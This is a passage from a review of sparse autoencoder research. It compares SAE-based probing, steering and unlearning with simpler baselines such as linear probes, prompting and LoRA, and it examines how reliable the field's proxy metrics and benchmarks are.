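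Dense linear probes did better than probes on sparse autoencoder latents. The team measured AUROC, which is the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Dense probes scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. The best single latent could not separate the training examples. Probes on about 20 latents could, and did well on new requests from the same sources, but generalised worse than the dense probes to the out-of-distribution set.

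It is less clear how much worse the SAE probes were. The post's summary has their performance as "distinctly worse", but in its detailed results, using five or more latents largely closed the gap to the dense probe. Even so, SAE probes required an SAE, which takes a lot of compute to train, and the dense probe was already close to perfect without one.

The team then checked whether it had used the wrong SAEs. The ones in its Gemma Scope release were trained on general pretraining text and might have missed concepts that matter mostly in conversations. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data did about as well, and adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE training data made no clear difference.

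SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. Among the latents that best separated the harmful texts from the harmless ones, they noticed one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless texts included questions, while every harmful text was an instruction. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison, and they doubt they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data. The comparison is therefore a little unfair to SAEs, because the dense probes were trained on data that SAEs had helped to clean.

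The same discovery undermines the reason for expecting SAEs to win. A latent for question marks was among the best at telling the training groups apart. If an SAE represents accidental features of a text as neatly as meaningful ones, restricting a probe to a few latents does not specially protect it from relying on the accidental ones. Smith and colleagues list this as one possible explanation, along with the possibilities that harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts and that the SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed them. The team suspects a mixture. This result and similar findings elsewhere led them to give SAE research a lower priority.

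### A toolkit with and without SAEs

A single task could easily be unrepresentative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each posing a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each dataset, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a classifier on those. They compared these classifiers with five standard ones trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, the usual linear probe.

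The team chose methods without looking at the test data, as someone would have to in practice. For each dataset, they tried every method in the toolkit, kept the one with the best validation score, and reported its score on the test data. They did this once with SAE probes in the toolkit and once without. Choosing by validation score guards against lucky wins, because anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will find some that win by chance.

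With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes as an option. Adding an option can lower the score because an SAE probe may do best on the validation data by luck and be chosen over a method that would have done better on the test data.

The team hadn't expected much from SAEs in such easy conditions, so it tried four harder ones:

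- *Scarce data.* The number of training examples ranged from 1,024 down to 2.
- *Unbalanced classes.* The share of "yes" examples ranged from 5% to 95%.
- *Wrong labels.* The team flipped up to half of the training labels.
- *Changed inputs.* On eight datasets the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language.

In the last two conditions, validation results predict test results poorly, so the team compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe. SAEs did not improve average performance in any of the four conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the inputs changed.

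In one failure, the task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the SAE had a latent labeled "mentions of living rooms". Used alone, this latent scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations. The team translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French. The label was accurate on everything that someone relying on it was likely to check, so that person would have had no warning of the failure. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude responded to several languages, but we can't assume that other latents do.

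### Early wins that disappeared

Kantamneni and colleagues several times thought they had found an advantage for SAEs, but the advantage disappeared when they built a better baseline. The clearest example concerns information spread over a whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues had first looked only at the last token, where SAE probes beat the baselines on just 2.2% of datasets. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary probes at detecting misuse related to biology. Their probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share rose to 19.6%, but the baseline in that comparison still saw only the last token.

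Bricken and colleagues had given their baseline the whole prompt too, by taking the highest value of each number in the activation across all tokens. They treated both methods the same way, but this step suits latents better than raw activations. The highest value of a latent for viruses shows whether viruses came up anywhere in the prompt, while a single number in a raw activation usually has no such meaning. If one token's activation is (3, −1) and another's is (−1, 3), taking the highest values gives (3, 3), which describes neither token.

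A fairer baseline lets the probe learn which tokens to attend to:

score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), where wₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. Training adjusts two lists of numbers, v and q. As in an ordinary probe, v determines what the probe detects, while q determines how much weight each token gets. With this method among the baselines, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won fell from 19.6% to 8.7%.

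Simpler methods also found flaws in datasets that had seemed to require an SAE to discover. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE latent often conflicted with the labels, and in many of those cases the label looked wrong. A panel of three language models judged 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels to be wrong. Logistic regression flagged the same mislabelled sentences. In another dataset, which compares human and AI writing, a latent for punctuation led the team to notice that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. When the team ran an ordinary probe for AI writing over millions of tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation.

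Some of the advantage remained. The single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences with wrong labels, which logistic regression had learned from. The two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse where the labels were right. Kantamneni and colleagues add that SAEs can be more convenient, since public websites already hold descriptions of the latents. They also note that an SAE splits a difference between two datasets into several parts, while a probe gives only one. These are reasons to use SAEs for exploring data, though they don't make SAEs better classifiers.

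### Steering

Controlling a model's behaviour was a more striking use of SAEs than detection. A version of Claude that described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge had suggested that latents might make this control precise. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) tested this at scale on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It took 500 concepts from published lists of what Gemma Scope latents stand for, so each concept should already have had a latent.

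For each steered answer, a language model acting as judge gave 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer that is fluent, follows the instruction and mentions the concept a little awkwardly scores 3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. If any of the three ratings is 0, the score is 0. This penalizes the usual failure of steering, in which strong steering produces the concept but makes the answer incoherent or unresponsive to the instruction.

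SAEs averaged 0.165 at steering, while telling the model to include the concept averaged 0.894. An answer with no zero on any of the three counts scores at least 1, so at most about one in six SAE-steered answers avoided a zero. At detecting the concepts, SAEs had an AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.940 for linear probes.

Linear probes were even worse than SAEs at steering, with an average score of 0.098. Templeton and colleagues similarly found in a small comparison that probe directions usually failed to steer Claude. The direction that best separates two groups of texts may not be one that the model uses to produce either group. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with the difference between the two groups' average activations worked better than steering with probes or SAEs.

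Prompting has an advantage in this comparison because developers train chatbots to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to someone who wants a poem about baseball and can just ask for one, but it might matter to a safety researcher, since steering would be most valuable on a model that hides what it knows or ignores instructions. *AxBench* doesn't cover such cases. Still, LoRA fine-tuning also beat SAEs by a wide margin, scoring 0.602 against 0.191 at layer 20 of the larger model.

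### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models forget hazardous biology without harming their other abilities. They used multiple-choice questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, to rule out guessing. The older model did so for 172 of 1,273 questions.

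When the researchers set to zero a latent that responded to text about evolution and natural selection, the model still answered a question on that subject correctly with over 99% confidence. They had to force the latent to about −20, a value it never takes on its own, before the model became just as confident in a wrong answer. That looks more like disruption than forgetting. To test this, they kept the latent as a trigger but pushed the model in a random latent's direction. This worked much less well in the newer model, so the specific direction mattered there. The random direction worked just as well as the original in the older model, which suggests that the SAE had mainly served to detect the topic in that case.

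The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method that changes the model's weights to disrupt its activations on hazardous text. When Farrell and colleagues used several latents at once, they removed about as much knowledge as RMU did. The SAE method did more damage than RMU to answers on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history, but less to the prediction of ordinary web text. Oddly, the older model chose option A on 62% of the questions after RMU. SAEs came much closer to the baseline here than in *AxBench*, but the researchers concluded that either the SAEs or the way of using them would have to improve. In March 2025, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* assessed the approach more favourably.

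### Two results in favour of SAEs

The best-known win for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came in December 2024 from Adam Karvonen and colleagues, writing for the research company Tilde. The company Benchify was using a language model to write automated software tests and didn't want them to contain regular expressions, which are compact patterns for searching text. Benchify had tried better prompts and had asked a second model to rewrite the results, but regular expressions kept appearing. Karvonen and colleagues used SAE latents to detect when the model was producing a regular expression and steer it away. This worked better than detecting and steering with directions from supervised probes.

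In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks wrote that if the result was right, it was the first known use of SAEs on a problem that someone had come across in practice. Marks, whose own team had used SAEs to remove a gender bias from a model, thought SAEs did better here partly because good examples that isolated the unwanted behaviour were hard to get. The other reason was that steering with latents had fewer side effects than editing a prompt that was already long and complicated, where each fix caused a new problem.

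He also thought there was about a 30% chance that the team had been unlucky with its probe data, and guessed that someone skilled at generating examples could train probes that beat the SAE. Others asked why Benchify couldn't just check the output for regular expressions, which are easy to spot, and have the model try again if it found any. Marks thought the team should test that. Benchify hadn't put the system into production because it was busy with other parts of its software.

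A second win for SAEs is stronger evidence that they are useful in practice. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese company. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could train the filter only on artificial messages, but the filter had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. SAE probes performed better under this change than ordinary probes and probes that learn which tokens to attend to, and Rakuten put the SAE probes into service.

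Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome, but it reports some results unfavorable to SAEs. On English text alone, SAE probes did not beat ordinary ones. A much smaller language model, fine-tuned for the task, matched them on one measure and beat them on the other. Goodfire argues for the probes because adding a new one takes almost no extra compute, whereas a fine-tuned model needs more training for each new thing it has to detect. It suggests several reasons why its findings differ from the earlier ones, including a larger gap between training and real data, an SAE with fewer latents for its size, and a task that requires a decision about every token. It hasn't established which of these matters.

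### Were the comparisons fair?

Labels gave the simpler probes less of an advantage over SAEs than it might seem. Researchers train SAEs without labels, but in both probing studies the SAE probes used the same labels as their rivals, first to select latents and then to weight them. The SAE itself only had to supply useful latents.

Smith and colleagues also ran an experiment that nearly removes the difference. They used the same labels to train ordinary dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes could use every direction, and no one had to pick latents for them. Compared with probes on the true activations, they lost at most about 0.002 in AUROC on familiar data. On the out-of-distribution data, they lost 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the ones further trained on chat. The probe on the true activations had put about one pair of requests in a thousand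 in the wrong order, and the probe on the original SAEs' reconstructions got about one in twenty wrong. Missing labels can't explain this loss, since both probes had the same labels. The SAE's reconstructions lose some of the model's information about harmful requests that a probe needs in unfamiliar cases.

A better objection is that each probing study started with a concept that people had defined and tested whether an SAE could find it. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that an SAE might instead have found the model's own concept, which almost matches harmful intent. A probe trained on human labels would then score higher, even though the SAE had described the model more faithfully. The commenter proposed testing predictions of what the model will do instead, such as whether it is about to refuse. Smith and colleagues accept that the SAE may be working as intended and that the probe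 may be mixing many concepts. They count the result against SAEs anyway, because people need to detect things like harmful intent.

Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage, in which case losing to logistic regression is weak evidence about how good the list is. They ran their main experiments at layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have lowered the SAEs' scores on tasks where another layer represents the concept more cleanly.

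These objections limit what the results show about the original bet, because its supporters hoped SAEs would reveal dangers that nobody had labelled, and a comparison on labelled data can't measure that. But they also hoped that a few examples would be enough, and the tests with scarce data, some using only two examples, found no average benefit. The regular-expression case and the latents that steered Claude where probes had failed do suggest a benefit. So SAEs may have an advantage when good examples are hard to collect, but it doesn't appear reliably.

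The SAEs may also have been poor, and most of the losses involve a single suite of them. DeepMind's test, *AxBench* and the main experiments of Kantamneni and colleagues all used Gemma Scope, as did Farrell and colleagues in their comparison with RMU. The teams also overlapped. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both probing studies, and Arthur Conmy worked on both the DeepMind test and the unlearning paper. The four negative results are therefore not fully independent evidence. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from another group, and reached the same conclusion.

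They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs seemed to make slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the differences between individual SAEs. A much better SAE could still exist, but this suggests that more than a year of improvements had not been leading towards one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) have since asked, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, whether SAEs even beat random baselines.

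Smith and colleagues say that no single failure should change anyone's mind very much, because nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best. They were worried instead by how few successes there were. If SAEs had been a big step forward, a year and a half of work by many people should have produced several clear wins over good baselines. This reading seems right. The evidence counts strongly against the idea that SAEs would improve most work with a model's activations, but only weakly against the idea that they would be useful for something.

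### Steering again, with better latents

Conclusions about steering have changed the most. Wu and colleagues had warned that the labels on the latents might be poor. People usually label a latent by the text on which it is active, but in May 2025 *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) showed that a latent that responds to a concept often doesn't produce it. Turning up a latent that was active on the word "primary" made the model repeat the word "school", as if it had just read "primary", rather than write about primary things. Turning up another latent, which promoted words for hair, produced sensible sentences about a girl's hair.

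Arad and colleagues therefore score each latent by its effect on the model's output. They turn the latent up while the model continues a neutral phrase, and measure how much more likely its associated words become. This requires one model run per latent and no labelled data. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B on the *AxBench* concepts.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
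| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between two groups' average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAEs in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAEs as rerun by Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAEs, only latents with a large effect on output | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Selecting latents accounts for only part of the apparent two- to threefold improvement in the last row. When Arad and colleagues repeated the original experiment without selection, they got higher scores than Wu and colleagues. At layer 31, the difference between the two teams' unselected scores makes up three quarters of the total gain. Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have drawn different instructions, or that the judge is unstable. Selection also removes the concepts whose latents do badly, while the scores for prompting and LoRA cover every concept. The higher average therefore doesn't help a user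 who wants one of the removed concepts.

A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels themselves. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and labeled each latent with the tag that best matched its activity. They kept only the best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. On several forums, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. It still scored lower than prompting.

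This shows that many latents do control the topics that a good label assigns to them. It is weaker evidence that SAEs have caught up with LoRA, because the LoRA score comes from the original concepts and the SAE scores come from new, simpler ones. Prompting also did better on the new topics, so LoRA might have too. The method also needs a large labelled dataset, so it loses the advantage that was supposed to justify training an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model. They recommend it more for research, where it can confirm that a label is correct, than for products.

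Their SAEs were again from the original Gemma Scope, so the improvement came from choosing and labelling latents better rather than from better SAEs. Choosing latents is still difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual method of picking the latents with the highest statistical scores does not find the best ones for steering, and that adding related latents whose directions are similar to a probe's can improve the selection.

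Each latent also needs its own steering strength, and finding it normally takes a series of trial runs. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from the SAE's weights alone which latents would be hard to steer with. Latents whose directions lie in crowded regions tended to need less steering, with a rank correlation of up to −0.55 between crowding and the amount needed. On Qwen3-8B, with SAEs of a newer design, the same measurements could predict whether a latent would steer the model at all, but not the strength it needed.

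## Did the field's own measures of progress track usefulness?

Researchers who proposed a new SAE design rarely tested whether it beat a probe or a prompt. They mostly reported three measures that don't require choosing a practical task. These were the reconstruction error at a given sparsity, the share of the model's performance that remains when it runs on the reconstructed activations, and a score for how well a language model can describe the latents. All three are proxies, which researchers try to improve in the hope that usefulness will follow. Newer designs improved reconstruction, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that this did not lead to better probes.

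### How the three measures work

Researchers usually report reconstruction as explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − m‖²)

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, and m is the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would score 0, and one that reconstructed every activation perfectly would score 1. Reconstruction gets easier as more latents are active, so researchers compare SAEs that have about the same number of active latents per token.

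An SAE can score perfectly on both sparsity and reconstruction and still be useless. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which presents a suite of eight tests for SAEs, describes an SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time. It could give every activation its own latent and reconstruct it without error, but nobody would learn anything from it.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also proves that two SAEs with the same error and sparsity can preserve different information. Suppose one text has the activation (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), where the first number tracks harmful intent and the second tracks grammar. One SAE reconstructs them as (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the other as (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). Both use one latent per text and have a total squared error of 0.25, but only the first keeps the full signal for harmful intent.

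The second measure, loss recovered, compares the model's prediction loss under three conditions:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L_model)

L_model is the normal loss, L_SAE is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the true activation, and L₀ is the loss when zeros replace the true activation. Bricken and colleagues reported a score of this kind, 94.5%, for their largest SAE.

The third measure is how well a language model's description of a latent predicts the latent's activity. Cunningham and colleagues used the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Many later studies instead test whether the description can be used to predict which new texts activate the latent, and report the share of correct yes-or-no answers, which takes less compute.

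Often, half of the new texts activate the latent and the other half are random, which inflates the scores of descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a latent is active on one text in 1,000, and its description fits all of those texts and 1% of the others. The description would score 99.5% on a balanced test, but in ordinary use only about one in eleven of the texts that fit it would activate the latent.

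### A tenth of the compute

Loss recovered can make a badly damaged model look almost intact. In 2024, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued that inserting one of the best available SAEs usually made a language model predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. He estimated this from scaling curves, which relate a model's loss to the compute used to train it. The best result he knew of was OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4, which reduced the model's performance to that of one trained with a tenth of the compute. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same figure. These estimates are for one SAE at one layer, but researchers have to insert several SAEs to trace a computation through several layers.

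The linear scale understates the damage because replacing a whole layer's activations with zeros almost destroys the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a loss of 2.0, models trained with a tenth and a hundredth of the compute have losses of 2.3 and 2.7, and replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss to 12. An SAE that raised the loss to 2.3 would recover 97% of the loss, and one that raised it to 2.7 would recover 93%. These percentages are high even though the last few tenths of a unit are the hardest to gain in training. Greenblatt used similar arithmetic in 2023 to argue for a threshold of about 99%.

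Leo Gao, who led the work on OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE, basically agreed. He supported measuring the damage in compute and thought comparing with zeros gave misleadingly large numbers. He also wanted to measure whether people can state exactly when each latent will be active. Neel Nanda accepted the point too, but said finding the right scaling curve for a model is usually hard. He guessed that SAEs could be useful despite the damage, and thought researchers should pay more attention to downstream tasks.

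The damage doesn't matter when someone only reads a latent to detect a topic, because this leaves the model's own activations unchanged. It is a serious problem for enumerative safety, which requires listing everything a model represents.

### Latents that miss cases

The sparsity penalty can also make a latent miss examples of the concept it seems to represent, a problem that *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls feature absorption. The researchers studied a Gemma Scope latent that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short". Instead, a latent that responded to the word "short" itself supplied the information about the first letter. Setting that latent to zero made the model much worse at naming the letter, but this had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from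 the latent.

It happens because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. With a separate latent for each, the total activity is 2. A single latent that points halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined latent, and the latent for S has to be inactive on "short", since otherwise the reconstruction would include the S direction twice.

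Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple case where one concept always implies another. They also found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not get rid of it. This is worrying for a safety monitor because a latent for deception could fail to activate on a particular kind of deception that has its own latent.

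### Different latents from the same data

If SAEs find the concepts that a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find roughly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its counterpart in the other SAE. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared.

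One SAE in a smaller pair had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87. The closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A good description therefore doesn't show that a latent is one of the model's own units, or that another SAE would have learned it.

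Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more reassuring account. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that most latents reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. The unstable latents also occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE, so the SAEs seem to have divided that region in different ways.

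This helps someone who wants to know a model's main contents more than someone who wants a complete inventory. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and the target of a safety audit may be rare. But most of the unstable latents responded to things like punctuation and word fragments.

### SAEs for random models

A measure of whether an SAE has found what a model learned should give a low score if the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the two kinds of SAE had similar description scores and reconstruction quality. Description scores fell to about chance only when the researchers fed the model fresh random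 noise in place of each token.

Text has structure of its own, and a random network can preserve it. If the word "file" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, an SAE can learn a latent for "file" even though the network has learned nothing about files.

Other researchers replied that this comparison was not new. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights and found many latents for single words, along with others they couldn't make sense of. These researchers suspected that single-word latents also explained the new result, because they are the easiest to describe. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that description scores separated random from trained models in the 2023 study. They also found lower scores for random models at small sizes, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

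Their own data partly support the critics. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but in random models it did not. So the SAE latents differed between trained and random models in a way that the description score did not reflect.

### Partly random SAEs

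Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred far more often than others. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 of these directions. They gave the SAEs the right number of latents and the right sparsity. The four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

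The team then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three partly random versions:

- *Random decoder.* Each latent's direction stays fixed at a random value, and the encoder learns when to use it.
- *Nearly random decoder.* Each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- *Random encoder.* The directions that determine when each latent is active stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

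The table shows results for one design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only one or five latents, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing uses RAVEL, a test in which researchers change latents to make the model output, for example, that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
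|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On descriptions, the SAE with the nearly random decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that the random versions match trained SAEs. The random decoder came closest on one-latent probing and the nearly random decoder came closest on editing, but no single version matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across all the designs, layers and models in their statistical tests, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in 30 of 30 comparisons, on one-latent probing in 21, and on editing in 20. The lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons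 is weak evidence that the SAEs performed equally well, because each SAE had only three runs.

Most of the editing score seems to be available without learning the right directions, although the nearly random decoder did have a lot of room to turn towards real concepts. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the team raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which cuts the 0.6 to about 0.31, the editing score only fell to 0.681.

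An SAE whose edits do nothing would also probably get about half marks on the editing test, because the score averages how well the SAE changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone. One random SAE for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and its probes did no better than guessing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing. On two of the three layers tested, even the fully trained SAEs scored only between 0.51 and 0.53.

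The experiment therefore shows that a high score on these measures is poor evidence that an SAE has found a model's concepts. It doesn't show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs.

### Testing the tests

SAEBench was meant to move the field beyond judging SAEs by reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues used it to compare more than 200 SAEs and concluded that gains on the usual proxy measures did not reliably lead to better practical performance. Their main example was the Matryoshka SAE, whose latents form nested groups, each trained to reconstruct the activation on its own. It was slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents.

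In May 2026, David Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, published *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which checked six of SAEBench's tests. Two of them, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), did badly. SCR starts with a biased classifier, such as one that confuses profession with gender, and measures how much switching off a few latents reduces the bias. TPP measures whether switching off the latents for one category damages that category's classifier more than the others.

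Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE. Scores varied by about 0.2% on a version of probing that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, while TPP scores with 50 latents switched off varied by 23%. One-latent probing on SAEBench's original five datasets was also fairly noisy, and two single runs had to differ by 0.035 before the difference was reliable. The trained SAE in the table above beat the random decoder by only 0.029 on this kind of test, so the test may have been too noisy to show a real advantage.

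Chanin also scored SAEs repeatedly during training. When the tests switched off 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. Even at the standard setting of ten latents, SCR scores fell for two of four SAEs.

The last check used artificial data with 16,384 known features. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, and 11 of 35 trained SAEs beat it on SCR at the standard setting. With 500 latents, the rank correlation between SCR scores and how well an SAE had recovered the true features was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. TPP scores at the standard setting had almost no correlation with this recovery. Probing scores tracked it much better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features that the SAEs had room to learn. Chanin couldn't run this check on description scores or RAVEL, which need real language.

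These results weaken some earlier evidence against reconstruction as a measure. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that SAEs trained to preserve a model's predictions had similar prediction losses to other SAEs but scored notably worse on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR. Only the RAVEL and absorption scores now provide much evidence. The case for Matryoshka SAEs relied partly on SCR and TPP too, although these SAEs also did best on RAVEL, absorption and probing.

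Chanin's audit also suggests why researchers kept returning to reconstruction error, which separated SAEs more clearly than any other measure. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, only seven of 34 scores could distinguish them with confidence. Four of those measured reconstruction, two came from probing on the 113 datasets, and one came from RAVEL. A researcher checking whether a small change helped gets a clear result from reconstruction error and mostly noise from the other measures, even if that result is weak evidence of usefulness.

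### Links to downstream results

Description scores correlated only weakly with steering scores. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared their description scores with their steering scores on the *AxBench* scale. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, so the SAE with the better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among those with several hundred active latents per token.

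The judge checks whether the steered text contains the concept in the latent's description, so a wrong description should lower the steering score by itself. We would therefore expect some correlation even if good descriptions had no deeper value, which makes 0.30 look even less impressive.

A latent's measured effect on the model's output was a better guide to steering. Arad and colleagues had already improved steering by selecting latents this way. Wang and colleagues turned up one latent at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words. Selecting the latents with the largest changes gave steering scores 53% higher on average than Arad and colleagues' method. Some of the gain may come from trying several groups of latents for each SAE and keeping the best. Among the selected latents, the correlation between description scores and steering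 fell to about zero.

None of the three standard measures was a good guide to downstream success. The measures that did better were closer to the task, such as a latent's effect on output for steering, or accuracy on many labelled datasets for detection. Researchers have recently started to use them. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) accept that good reconstruction doesn't establish that an SAE has learned useful features, and test their new method on RAVEL and the 113 datasets. With one latent and the largest dictionary, it reached 0.789 accuracy, compared with 0.774 for a Matryoshka SAE trained on the same amount of data. But they compared it only with other ways of learning a dictionary. To know whether the new method is useful, a funder would need to see it compared with ordinary probes, as Kantamneni and colleagues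 had done for SAEs on the same datasets.

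## Where have sparse autoencoders helped safety work?

SAEs lost most of the direct comparisons of early 2025, but researchers kept finding uses for them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried to explain why. They first published the argument in June 2025 as *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

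Peng and colleagues observed that SAEs had been outperformed on tasks that start with a concept but had done well on tasks where a concept is the answer. In detection, steering and unlearning, someone names a concept, such as sycophancy, and needs a tool that does something with it. Other tasks start with a question, such as "What makes people click on a headline?", and need a concept as the answer.

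Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to working with known ones. For a known concept, a probe can use information that an SAE's reconstruction loses, and a chatbot will usually include the concept in its output when asked. But an SAE can list concepts that nobody has named, which neither a probe nor a prompt can do. Errors also do less harm in discovery. If a latent for protests misses half the headlines about protests, a detector that relies on it will miss them too. A researcher who uses the same latent to form the hypothesis that such headlines attract clicks can still test it against every headline.

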